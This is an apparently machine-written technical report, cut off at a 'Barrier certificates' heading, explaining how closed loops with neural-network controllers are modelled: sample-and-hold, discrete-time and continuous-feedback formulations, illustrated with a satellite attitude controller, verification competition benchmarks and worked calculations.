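# Neural-network controllers in cyber-physical systems: how the closed loop is modelled

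## The parts of the loop: plant, sensor, network and actuator

A cyber-physical system is a physical process joined to computers that measure it and act on it. The process changes what the computers calculate, and their output in turn changes the process. *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), makes this feedback part of the definition, so a computer that only logs temperatures does not qualify. These systems can be small or large. *Context, Foundations and Impact of Cyber-Physical Systems*, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, includes a US definition whose examples range from pacemakers to the national power grid.

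Control engineers divide a cyber-physical system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a satellite, a car or a pendulum on a motor. The controller receives measurements of the plant and sends commands to it. Traditionally, the controller was a formula that an engineer derived from the physics. In a growing number of systems, it is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training.

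### One cycle of the loop

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned a satellite in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as the first success of its kind. The network controlled the attitude (the direction in which a satellite points) of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. The control loop ran once per second.

A gyroscope measured how fast the satellite was rotating about each of its three axes. Software added up these rates over time to estimate the current attitude, then compared the estimate with the target to get the attitude error. The controller's observation was a list of 39 numbers, which included the attitude error, the rotation rates and the speeds of the reaction wheels. The network used this list to compute three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each wheel. The software multiplied each number by the maximum torque of a wheel and clipped any result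 that exceeded the safety limits. A reaction wheel is a flywheel inside the satellite. When its motor speeds it up in one direction, the satellite's body turns in the other. The gyroscope then measured the new rotation rates, and the next cycle began.

The first manoeuvre took 114 seconds, and about as many decisions, to bring the error below one degree on all axes. The network then held the satellite there for more than four minutes, under tight limits on wheel speed and torque that it had not been trained with, because the team added the clipping later. A separate program would have shut the controller down at once if the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The network, scaling and clipping acted on the satellite together, so "controller" has to mean all three.

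The satellite also kept moving during the second between two decisions. The simulator that Djebko and colleagues used for training ran ten physics steps for each action of the network.

### State, action and differential equation

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between tools that try to prove properties of systems controlled by neural networks. One test problem is a pendulum, a ball on a massless rod that a motor has to bring towards the upright position. The motor's torque T is the action, which is the controller's output and the plant's input.

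The state is the list of numbers that, together with the future actions, determines how the plant will move. The pendulum's state has two entries, the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω. Both are needed because a pendulum leaning 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and swinging back up will move differently from one leaning 0.2 radians and falling.

A differential equation gives the rate at which each entry of the state changes, at every instant. For the pendulum there are two:

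dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cω) / (mL²)

The top line defines angular velocity. In the bottom line, the sin θ term is gravity, which pulls the ball away from upright, and the other term contains the motor's torque and the friction c. Sasaki and colleagues set the mass m and the length L to 0.5, the friction to zero and g to 1 (so this is not Earth's gravity), which reduces the bottom line to dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T. At θ = 1, gravity accelerates the ball downwards at 2 × 0.84 = 1.68, and a torque of −0.21 cancels this. With that torque, a pendulum at rest stays put, and one that is already falling keeps falling at the same speed.

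The policy, written π, is the function that takes a state, or an observation of it, and returns an action. A policy need not be learned. InnoCube's original controller, for example, essentially multiplies the attitude error by one constant and the rotation rate by another, adds the results, and applies torque in the opposite direction. Its developers tuned the constants by hand. The neural network does the same job with a far more complicated function.

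### The network

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a series of layers and never travel backwards. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the sum. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, write the whole of layer ℓ in one line:

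V_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ V_{ℓ−1} + B_ℓ)

Here V_ℓ is the list of outputs of layer ℓ, W_ℓ is the table of weights, B_ℓ is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. Such a network has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output.

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the simplest common activation function: ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one neuron in a pendulum controller computes ReLU(θ + 0.5ω). With the pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians, the neuron outputs 0.2, and a later layer can turn this into a corrective torque. If the pendulum is at the same angle but swinging back at −0.6 radians per second, the sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero and adds no push. In a ReLU network whose last layer only forms weighted sums, the torque is therefore a linear function of angle and velocity within each region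 of the state space, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. InnoCube's network instead uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

### How a network becomes a controller

One way to train the network is reinforcement learning. The network controls a plant, nearly always a simulated one, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to maximize the total reward (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022, *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*). Djebko and colleagues trained the InnoCube satellite's network entirely in simulation, with training set to 500 million steps for the part that drives the wheels. They randomly varied the satellite's simulated moments of inertia by up to 15 percent so that the network would not depend on one exact set of physical constants.

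The other way to train the network is behaviour cloning, in which engineers run a controller that already works, record which action it takes in each state, and fit a network to the recordings. This method produced the pendulum controllers in the competition. For another test problem, a simple model of a car, the recordings came from a model predictive controller, which forecasts the plant's motion and solves an optimisation problem to choose each action.

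The main reason to train a network to copy a controller that already works is speed. Solving an optimisation problem at every step takes a lot of computation, whereas a network stores a complicated control law in a form that small onboard computers can evaluate quickly. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists this advantage among the reasons for the field's interest in networks, which goes back to at least the late 1980s.

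*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power-system regulation as current uses of neural-network controllers. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 controllers built in Simulink, software that many engineers use to design control systems as block diagrams. Of these, 31 were traditional and 31 were "AI-enabled", mostly by reinforcement learning, though five used fuzzy logic, an older technique. Blocks that enforce explicit limits on a signal were largely absent from the AI-enabled controllers. Yusuf and Gaaloul interpret this as safety moving from the visible structure into the training. Their models come from open repositories and include vendor examples and competition problems, so they may differ from what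 companies ship; InnoCube, for example, kept its limits.

### Why testing the network alone does not settle safety

Whether a network's output is dangerous depends on where the plant is and how fast it is moving. One example from the competition is VerticalCAS, a set of nine small ReLU networks that advise a pilot, once a second, to climb, descend or carry on. In the test problem, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is sinking towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds.

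Sasaki and colleagues report results from CORA, one of the competing tools, for a simulated pilot that always chose the middle one of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks in all four cases, CORA proved the system safe for starting sink rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5.

The problem's equations show that no network could have passed at an initial descent rate of 25.5 feet per second. The hardest pull-up the rules allow is a third of g, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and immediately pulls up that hard is 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which is already inside the forbidden zone. The system would fail even if the networks gave the best available advice every time, and inspecting their outputs one by one would reveal no error.

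Small errors also matter, because they add up in a loop. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering networks offline, by comparing their steering angles on a fixed set of images with the correct ones, and online, by letting them steer a simulated car. The offline tests missed many of the safety violations that the online tests exposed, because the individual steering errors were small but accumulated as the car drove. Good offline results were therefore weak evidence of safety, though large offline errors always led to severe violations online. The team looked for conditions under which the two kinds of test would agree, and found none where the probability of agreement exceeded 71 percent.

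*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between offline and closed-loop tests to the states on which each test scores the policy. An offline test uses states that an expert driver passed through, while a closed-loop test uses states produced by the policy's own earlier actions. Recordings of competent driving contain few images of a car drifting towards the kerb, but a slightly inaccurate network will end up in that position.

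Offline scores have improved since 2021 and have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for driving systems on an offline benchmark and a closed-loop one, and finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall scores. However, the comparison covers only eight systems, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The offline score for avoiding collisions, the part most closely related to safety, had a correlation of only 0.45.

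The one exception is that sometimes one can use a model of the plant to prove that the whole system is safe provided that the network's output satisfies some inequality. It is then enough to check the network by itself. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) does this for a car in the wind. The argument still depends on the plant, because the inequality is derived from the plant model.

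### A running example, and three ways to model time

The running example is a plant with a single state variable x and a single action u:

dx/dt = x + u

With u = 0, this plant is at rest only at x = 0, and any disturbance makes it move away from that point. The further x is from 0, the faster it moves away, and with time in seconds it doubles about every 0.7 seconds. A pendulum near the upright position behaves similarly, because gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans.

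The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons:

π(x) = −3 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(−x)

At x = 2 the left-hand neuron outputs 2 and the other outputs 0, so the action is −6. At x = −2 the two outputs are swapped and the action is 6. The action is exactly −3x for every x, so any problem in this loop cannot come from training error.

The network's output can still push x away from zero if it is out of date. At x = 1 the network outputs −3, which makes dx/dt equal to −2, so x moves back towards zero. If the plant receives that same −3 when x is −1, dx/dt is −4, and x moves away from zero faster than it would with no controller. The network would never output −3 at x = −1, but the plant might still be receiving the −3 that the network computed a moment earlier, when x was 1.

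Whether that can happen depends on how one models time.

- The sample-and-hold model, which Tian and colleagues use, keeps the plant continuous but has the controller read the state only once every δ seconds and hold its action constant in between.
- The discrete-time model, as in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), leaves out the motion between decisions and keeps only a map from the current state and action to the next state.
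- The continuous-feedback model, which Tuncali and colleagues use, has the action follow the state at every instant, so that plant and network merge into one differential equation with no time step.

Researchers often choose between discrete and continuous models for convenience. The wind example uses a discrete model for simplicity, although the paper presenting it calls a continuous one the better description. In the 2026 competition, the tool immrax treated every problem as continuous feedback because it supports nothing else. The models differ in whether the plant can enter an unsafe state between two decisions, how long the time step can be before a helpful action becomes harmful, how a late or incomplete measurement affects the loop, and how much of the real motion a proof covers.

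## The sample-and-hold model: a continuous plant and a controller that acts every δ seconds

Tian and colleagues write the sample-and-hold model as a list of six parts:

D = ⟨S, S⁰, A, π, f, δ⟩

The table shows each item in the list for two plants: the running example, dx/dt = x + u, and a plant with two state variables that Tian and colleagues use as an example.

| Part | Meaning | Running example | Two-variable example |
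|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every number x | every pair (x₁, x₂) |
| S⁰ | the possible starting states | x = 1 | x₁ and x₂ both between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| A | the possible actions | every number u | every number a |
| π | the policy, from state to action | −3x | a trained network |
| f | the rate of change, from state and action | x + u | x₂ − x₁³ for x₁, and a for x₂ |
| δ | the time step | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

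The value of 0.2 seconds comes from *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which uses the same two-variable plant. The paper's definition has the same six parts in different notation, (X, U, F, κ, δ_c, X₀).

### What each part fixes and what it leaves out

S contains every combination of values that the plant's variables can take. Tian and colleagues specify an unsafe region and a goal region separately for each task, outside the six parts, so the same D can be used for several safety questions.

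S⁰ is usually a region, either because nobody knows the starting state exactly or because the system has to work from anywhere in it. S⁰ has no probabilities attached, so a start at (0.7, 0.9), in a corner of the square, counts as much as a start in the middle. The system is unsafe if even one starting state in S⁰ leads to a violation.

The action set A can be a continuous range or a short list. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) tries to prove that ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is safe. In ACAS Xu, A has five members: fly straight, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

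The single letter π covers a lot of machinery, because it stands for everything between the plant's true state and the plant's input. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, break it into four functions: a sensor, a preprocessing step, the network and a postprocessing step. In their spacecraft-docking example, the state contains the craft's position and velocity in a plane, plus a speed limit that tightens as the craft nears its target. Preprocessing divides the two position coordinates by 1,000, doubles the two velocities and adds the overall speed, so the network receives six numbers. The network's two outputs then pass through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the results are the two thrust forces. (Wang and colleagues use the letter π for the sensor alone, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers side by side.)

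π also has no memory in Tian and colleagues' definition, and some real controllers do. The version of ACAS Xu that Clavière and colleagues analyse replaces more than 2 gigabytes of lookup tables with 45 small networks, and the previous advice to the aircraft helps to determine which network runs next. Two identical encounters can therefore produce different turns. Clavière and colleagues deal with this by counting the current command as part of the state of the whole loop.

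The function f does not account for wind or for a wrong estimate of the plant's mass, and because δ is a single number, the model also leaves out controllers that run late.

### One step of the loop

At time iδ, the controller observes the state s_i, and the network computes the action a_i = π(s_i). The plant receives a_i as a constant input for the next δ seconds, while its state evolves according to the differential equation f. At the end of this period, the controller observes the new state, s_{i+1}, and the cycle repeats.

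As Huang and colleagues point out, a new action from the controller changes the plant's dynamics but not its current state. The state continues from the same value, without a jump, under a different equation.

To find s_{i+1} one has to add up the plant's rate of change over the step, which means taking an integral. Any time t is some number k of complete steps plus a remainder t′ between 0 and δ, so t = kδ + t′. The state at that time is

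s(kδ + t′) = s_k + ∫₀^{t′} f( s(kδ + τ), π(s_k) ) dτ

where τ is the time since the last decision. (Tian and colleagues print the integration variable as x, but it is time.) The function f has two inputs here. The first, s(kδ + τ), is the moving state, which changes throughout the step. The second, π(s_k), stays frozen at the value that the network computed at the start of the step. Because the state moves, one cannot in general just multiply the initial rate by t′. To get s_k itself, one starts from s₀ and applies the formula k times with t′ = δ.

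### A step with an exact solution

In the running example the action during step k is −3x_k, which is a fixed number, so the plant follows

dx/dt = x − 3x_k

Write z for x − 3x_k. Since 3x_k does not change during the step, z and x change at the same rate, and the equation becomes dz/dt = z. A quantity whose rate of change equals itself grows exponentially, so z(t′) = z(0) e^{t′}. At the start of the step x equals x_k, which makes z(0) equal to −2x_k. Adding 3x_k back gives

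x(kδ + t′) = (3 − 2e^{t′}) x_k

and, at the end of the step,

x_{k+1} = (3 − 2e^δ) x_k

With δ = 0.5, the factor is 3 − 2 × 1.6487 = −0.297. A trace that starts at 1 continues with −0.297, 0.088 and −0.026. The state shrinks towards zero and changes sign at every step.

The hold causes the sign changes. At the start, x is 1 and the action is −3. After 0.405 seconds, x reaches 0, and a controller that sampled the state then would output 0. This controller does not sample again for another 0.095 seconds. The action stays at −3 until then, so x falls to −0.297 and is still falling at 3.297 per second. The network then receives −0.297 and outputs 0.892, and x starts to rise at 0.595 per second. The trajectory is continuous at this point but has a sharp corner. With a longer δ, x goes further past zero, and above a certain δ the overshoot grows from step to step (this threshold is derived in the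 section on the time step).

### A step that needs a computer

Most plants have no such formula. Tian and colleagues' two-variable plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³

dx₂/dt = a

Suppose the system starts at (0.8, 0.8) and the network outputs a = −1 (a trained network would supply its own value). The second variable falls at a constant 1 per second, from 0.8 to 0.6. The first variable's rate of change depends on both variables and includes a cubic term, which rules out the kind of solution that worked for the running example.

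Numerical integration handles this by dividing the step into small pieces and updating the rate in each. At the start, x₁ rises at 0.8 − 0.512 = 0.288 per second. Halfway through the step, the state is about (0.821, 0.700) and x₁ is rising half as fast. At the end, the state is about (0.830, 0.600) and the rate is down to 0.028. Forward Euler, a shortcut that comes up again with the discrete-time model, uses the initial rate for the whole 0.2-second step and would give x₁ = 0.858.

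The small pieces are part of the calculation and are unrelated to δ. The network neither reads the state nor changes its action between one piece and the next. The same is true of the ten physics steps that the InnoCube simulator ran for every action.

In the full loop, the network would next take (0.830, 0.600) as input and compute a new action. Huang and colleagues proved that their own trained ReLU network drives the system from every starting state in the square into a goal region around the origin in nine steps, or 1.8 seconds.

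### When a step has exactly one outcome

The integral formula only makes sense if a state and a held action determine a single motion. Huang and colleagues guarantee this by requiring f to be continuous in the action and Lipschitz continuous in the state. Lipschitz continuous means there is a constant L such that, under the same action, the rates of change at any two states a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. In the running example L is 1. The rates at x = 2 and x = 5, for instance, differ by exactly 3, which is the distance between the two states.

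Clavière and colleagues extend the argument from one step to a whole run. The action is constant during the first step, so by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem the differential equation has exactly one solution from the starting state. The state at the end of that step is the starting state of the second, where the theorem applies again, and so on. The pieces join into one continuous trajectory. The loop is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same starting state always leads to the same trajectory, however complicated the network is.

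The condition is stricter than it looks, and the two-variable example already breaks it. The curve x₁³ gets steeper without limit as x₁ grows, so no single L works for all states. Here this does no harm, because the term enters with a minus sign and pulls x₁ back towards zero. Another of Huang and colleagues' test problems has the opposite sign:

dx₁/dt = x₁³ − x₂, dx₂/dt = x₃, dx₃/dt = u

Suppose that x₁ starts at 2, the other two variables start at zero and the network outputs zero. Then x₂ stays at zero and x₁ follows dx₁/dt = x₁³. The exact solution goes to infinity after 1/(2 × 2²) = 0.125 seconds. The time step is 0.2 seconds, so there is no state s₁ for the controller to read. Huang and colleagues start x₁ between 0.38 and 0.40, which is low enough to avoid this problem.

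Nešić and Postoyan, in their encyclopedia entry *Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems*, call this a finite escape time and describe it as a fundamental obstacle to any guarantee that has to hold from every starting state with one fixed time step. A guarantee for a limited region of starting states is often still possible if the step is short enough. No real plant's state goes to infinity, and the differential equation stops describing the plant well long before its solution does, which is one more reason to restrict S⁰ to states where f is credible.

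### Reachable sets

Write φ(s, t) for the state at time t of a trajectory that started at s. Tian and colleagues define two reachable sets, one for a moment and one for an interval:

Reach^t(S⁰) = { φ(s, t) : s in S⁰ }

Reach^[0,t](S⁰) = { φ(s, τ) : s in S⁰ and 0 ≤ τ ≤ t }

The set at time t contains the state of every trajectory at that moment. The set during [0, t] contains every state that any trajectory has passed through by time t.

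Suppose the running example can start anywhere from 0.5 to 1. One step of 0.5 seconds multiplies the state by −0.297, so the snapshot at the end of the step runs from −0.297 to −0.149. The set during the step runs from −0.297 to 1. If the unsafe states are those from 0.1 to 0.2, neither the starting set nor the snapshot contains any of them, but every trajectory passes through them during the step. Proving that the plant never enters an unsafe state therefore requires the set during the step.

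The snapshot is still necessary because the network reads the state only at the decision moment. Feeding the whole interval set into the next step would include states such as x = 0.7, which the plant left long before the controller next sampled the state. The result would still contain all the true trajectories, but also many impossible ones. Tian and colleagues therefore compute both sets at every step. The section on proofs covers how a tool can do this for infinitely many starting states and a large network.

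### Sampled-data control and hybrid systems

Control engineers worked with this loop long before anyone put a trained network into it. Their name for it is a sampled-data system, which Nešić and Postoyan define as a continuous-time plant under the control of a digital computer. Two converters stand between the plant and the computer. An analog-to-digital converter, the sampler, measures the plant at moments t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. A digital-to-analog converter turns the computer's list of numbers back into a signal for the actuators, and it has to output something between one number and the next. The usual choice is to keep the last number:

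u(t) = u(t_k) for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}

This is called a zero-order hold because a constant is a polynomial of degree zero. A first-order hold continues along the straight line through the last two values. Tian and colleagues' assumption that actions stay constant during each time step is a zero-order hold.

Nešić and Postoyan call the theory of linear sampled-data systems mature and describe nonlinear ones as much less understood. A loop with a neural-network controller falls in the less understood class even if the plant is linear, because the controller is nonlinear.

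The other tradition is the study of hybrid systems, in which some quantities flow continuously and others jump. A thermostat is the textbook case, with a room temperature that drifts and a heater that switches on and off. To put the sample-and-hold loop in this form, one adds the held action u and a clock c to the plant's state s. Between decisions all three flow:

ds/dt = f(s, u), du/dt = 0, dc/dt = 1

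When the clock reaches δ, the system jumps. The action u changes to π(s), the clock resets to zero, and s stays the same. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses part of this construction in its calculations. It starts each control cycle from pairs of a plant state and a network output, and follows each pair through the cycle.

Between decisions, the extra variables are needed because x alone does not determine the plant's future, which also depends on the held action and the time left until the next decision. Part-way through the first step of the running example, x passes 0.5 while the plant is receiving −3. If a decision fell at x = 0.5, the plant would receive −1.5 instead, and its future would differ even though x is the same.

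One could also translate the network itself into a hybrid automaton, a standard formal model with a list of modes and a differential equation for each. Huang and colleagues report that this usually takes a great deal of computation because there are so many modes. Their method keeps the network as a function and computes a new approximation of it at each step.

### The loop as a hybrid program

A hybrid program is a piece of code in which a differential equation can be a statement. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use this notation to prove things about a car that a neural network drives on a highway. KeYmaera X is the software that checks the proofs. In the notation, the running example is

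( u := −3x ; t := 0 ; { x′ = x + u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ δ } )*

The sign := assigns a value, and the semicolon means "and then". A prime marks a rate of change, so x′ is dx/dt. The part in curly brackets lets x and the clock t change continuously while the condition after the & holds, and the star repeats the whole loop any number of times.

The program lets the plant flow for any duration that satisfies t ≤ δ, so one pass through the loop may last 0.5 seconds and the next 0.2. δ is therefore only an upper bound on the time between decisions. Appending the test ?(t = δ) fixes the period at δ, because it discards every run that stopped early.

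A safety claim in this logic has the form "after every run of the program, the state is safe". Since a run may stop early, in the middle of a flow, the claim covers the states between decisions as well as those at the decision moments. With the test ?(t = δ) in place, the claim would cover only the decision moments, and the safety of the motion in between would need a separate claim.

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately crude car. It sits at position p on a line, the controller sets its velocity v directly, and p must stay above zero. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. The loop is

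( v := * ; ?(p + Tv > 0) ; t := 0 ; { p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T } )*

Here v := * picks any velocity, and the test after it keeps only those that would leave p positive after T seconds. To prove that p stays positive forever, suppose that p is positive at some decision. The velocity is constant until the next decision, so the car moves in a straight line towards p + Tv. Both ends of that line are positive, so every point between them is too. Therefore p is still positive whenever the next decision comes, and the same argument applies again.

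The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses v. Any controller that passes the test whenever p is positive is safe, so one can check a neural network by itself, as in the wind example.

In the highway model, the network outputs three numbers, and the largest determines whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The car must react at least every T seconds, but the intervals can vary, and the other car may change its acceleration at any time. On each pass, the program may either run the car's controller or, if fewer than T seconds have gone by since it last ran, skip it.

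The plant in this model also has a discontinuity, which occurs when the car stops. Under constant braking, the equation "rate of change of speed = acceleration" would make the stopped car roll backwards, so Prebet and colleagues add a statement that sets the acceleration to zero when the car stops. In the six-part definition, this rule would have to be part of f, which would then change abruptly at zero speed and no longer be Lipschitz continuous.

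### The case for the model

The sample-and-hold model reflects how the equipment works: the control software runs periodically, and the aircraft or pendulum keeps moving between runs. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* justifies the model by noting that neural-network controllers usually run on digital hardware. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) adds that in practice the network cannot be evaluated at every instant, so the plant has to receive a held value between evaluations.

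The further the plant moves in one time step, the more its behaviour between decisions matters. In the ACAS Xu problem, it moves a long way. Clavière and colleagues model one aircraft flying at 700 feet per second and the other at 600, with a decision once a second, and count it as a collision if the two come within 500 feet of each other. If the aircraft meet head-on, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second, and the intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.77 seconds. It can therefore enter the zone just after one decision and leave before the next, in which case the states at the decision moments would show no collision. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier safety analysis of ACAS Xu for examining the aircraft only at separate instants.

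Nešić and Postoyan compare the three kinds of model and also conclude that only a sampled-data model captures the true behaviour. They consider continuous-time models useful only when the time step is very small, and they see the missing motion between samples as the main drawback of discrete-time models. The other two models can also be derived from the sampled-data model. Discarding the motion between decisions gives the discrete-time model, and letting δ shrink to zero gives the continuous-feedback model. Neither contains enough information to reconstruct the sampled-data model.

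This is a strong argument about accuracy but a weaker one about which model to use, because the more faithful model is also harder to work with. Nešić and Postoyan themselves write that the tools for designing controllers directly from such models still need development. The other two models therefore remain useful, particularly where the time step is short or the plant is slow.

### What the model takes for granted

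The sample-and-hold model is more faithful to real systems than the alternatives, but it still makes four idealising assumptions that those systems satisfy only roughly.

The model assumes that the action is constant during a step. This may well be true of the command, but it need not be true of the force on the plant, since a motor takes time to reach a new torque. Clavière and colleagues admit that a plant which responds instantly to a new command is "not quite realistic", but they keep the assumption because it is common. A simple fix is to treat the motor as part of the plant. The actual torque becomes another state variable, with its own differential equation that draws it towards the commanded value. This makes the state larger, but it lets the torque change smoothly when the command jumps.

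The model assumes an exact period, but computers sometimes run late. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* allows decisions at any increasing sequence of times, and Prebet and colleagues only limit the gap between decisions. The running example tolerates irregular timing well. A step of length h multiplies the state by 3 − 2e^h, which lies between −0.297 and 1 for every h up to 0.5. If x starts at 1, it therefore stays between −1 and 1 under any mixture of steps up to half a second long.

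The model assumes that someone knows f. This is probably the hardest of the four assumptions to satisfy, because every real plant has friction, loads and disturbances that nobody has measured exactly. A common remedy is to replace the single rate of change with a range. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm, with a zero-order hold and a precomputed table of actions in place of a network. It adds an unknown error between −w and w to each component of f, and allows a similar margin for errors in the measured state. One state and one action then lead to a set of possible next states, and the controller has to be safe for all of them. Narendra and colleagues choose w from errors recorded while the arm was moving, so their guarantee depends on how well those recordings represent the errors that can occur.

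Sometimes f is wrong in a cruder way. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator for their highway problem did not match its own written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed by 5, and a simpler controller underneath adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore speed up to 15 when told to brake. Proofs about the written f do not apply to a network whose actions have that meaning, so Prebet and colleagues had to train a new one with direct control of braking and acceleration.

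The last assumption is that the network computes its action instantly, so that a_i, which depends on the state at time iδ, also takes effect at time iδ. Clavière and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the controller reads the state at the start of one period and its command reaches the plant at the start of the next. The computer therefore has up to a full period to finish, and each action, when it takes effect, is based on a state that is one period old.

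## The discrete-time model: a map from state and action to next state

In the discrete-time model, a single function F takes the current state and action and returns the state at the next decision:

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, a_k), with a_k = π(s_k)

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, a controlled system has seven parts:

M = (S, S₀, A, F, π, R, S_u)

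S, S₀, A and π mean the same as in the sample-and-hold model. F replaces both the differential equation and the time step. The paper writes it as f, but this report uses F to distinguish it from the rate of change. R is the reward function, which returns a number for each combination of state, action and next state. S_u is the unsafe set, which must not overlap with S₀.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use the same definition but leave the unsafe set out of it. Both papers call the resulting sequence of states a trajectory, although it is a trace and does not describe how the state changes between decisions.

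### Where the map comes from

The best map comes from solving the differential equation exactly over one time step. In the running example, dx/dt = x + u, the sum x + u grows by a factor of e^δ while u stays constant, so

x_{k+1} = e^δ x_k + (e^δ − 1) u_k

With δ = 0.5, the map is x_{k+1} = 1.649x_k + 0.649u_k, and substituting u_k = −3x_k gives the factor −0.297 from the previous section. An exact map therefore agrees with the sample-and-hold model at every decision moment. The time step now appears only through the coefficients 1.649 and 0.649.

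Most nonlinear plants have no such formula, and the modeller has to approximate. Apart from VerticalCAS, the benchmarks in the 2026 competition start from differential equations, and Sasaki and colleagues convert them to discrete time with forward Euler:

s_{k+1} = s_k + δ f(s_k, a_k)

A single Euler step is quick to compute but can be inaccurate. In the two-variable example, where x₁ started at 0.8, one Euler step gave 0.858 and integration gave 0.830, so the Euler estimate of the rise was nearly twice the true value. Ten Euler steps of 0.02 seconds, with the action held constant throughout, gave 0.832.

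Euler can also change how an action works. For the competition's pendulum, with its step of 0.05 seconds, the Euler map is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + 0.05 ω_k

ω_{k+1} = ω_k + 0.05 (2 sin θ_k + 8T_k)

The torque T is missing from the top line, so the motor cannot affect the angle until one step later. At this step length the error is small, since a torque of 1 really moves the angle by only about 0.01 radians in one step. In the running example with δ = 0.5 it is not small: the Euler map sends every state to exactly zero in one step and hides the overshoot completely. (The section on the time step deals with such errors.)

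A map can also come from data. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, model the plant as

s_{k+1} = N(s_k, a_k) + ε_k

where N is a neural network that predicts the next state and ε_k is its error. The controller in their work is ordinary software, for a water tank and a car engine, and they search it for flaws that could cause physical damage. A learned map spares the engineer from writing down any physics, and recordings from the decision moments are enough to train it. But proofs about the real plant then need an upper limit on ε_k, and Tsujio and colleagues assume that someone supplies one.

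### Markov decision processes

F always returns the same next state for the same state and action. A Markov decision process replaces it with probabilities. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, define one as

(S, A, T, R, γ)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Their teaching example is a slippery floor with a pit in the middle. An agent that tries to move up does so with probability 0.7 and slides down, left or right with probability 0.1 each. The deterministic map is the special case in which one next state has probability 1.

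"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If they also depend on earlier events, the state must record those events.

A Markov decision process does not include a policy, because it describes the task and a training algorithm has to find the policy. After training, the policy π is fixed, and the remaining question is how the closed loop will behave. A deterministic map suits a yes-or-no question about safety if the physics is predictable enough. If wind or a human pilot makes the next state uncertain, one can either bound the disturbance and require safety for every value within the bounds, or use probabilities and ask how likely an accident is.

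### Why people use it

The main reason to use a discrete-time model is that training already does. Reinforcement learning works with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. One of its basic equations, due to Richard Bellman, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over all actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, for taking action a in state s and the best available action at every later step. An algorithm can start with a guess for Q and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The best policy then picks the action with the highest Q. The equation does not represent motion during a step. The InnoCube simulator ran ten physics steps per action, and the training algorithm treated them as a single transition from one state to the next.

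Randomness is also easier to handle in discrete time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next state, whereas the continuous-time equivalent is a differential equation with random terms, which takes considerably more mathematics.

Proofs benefit as well, because a claim about runs of any length can reduce to a claim about a single step.

### Barrier certificates

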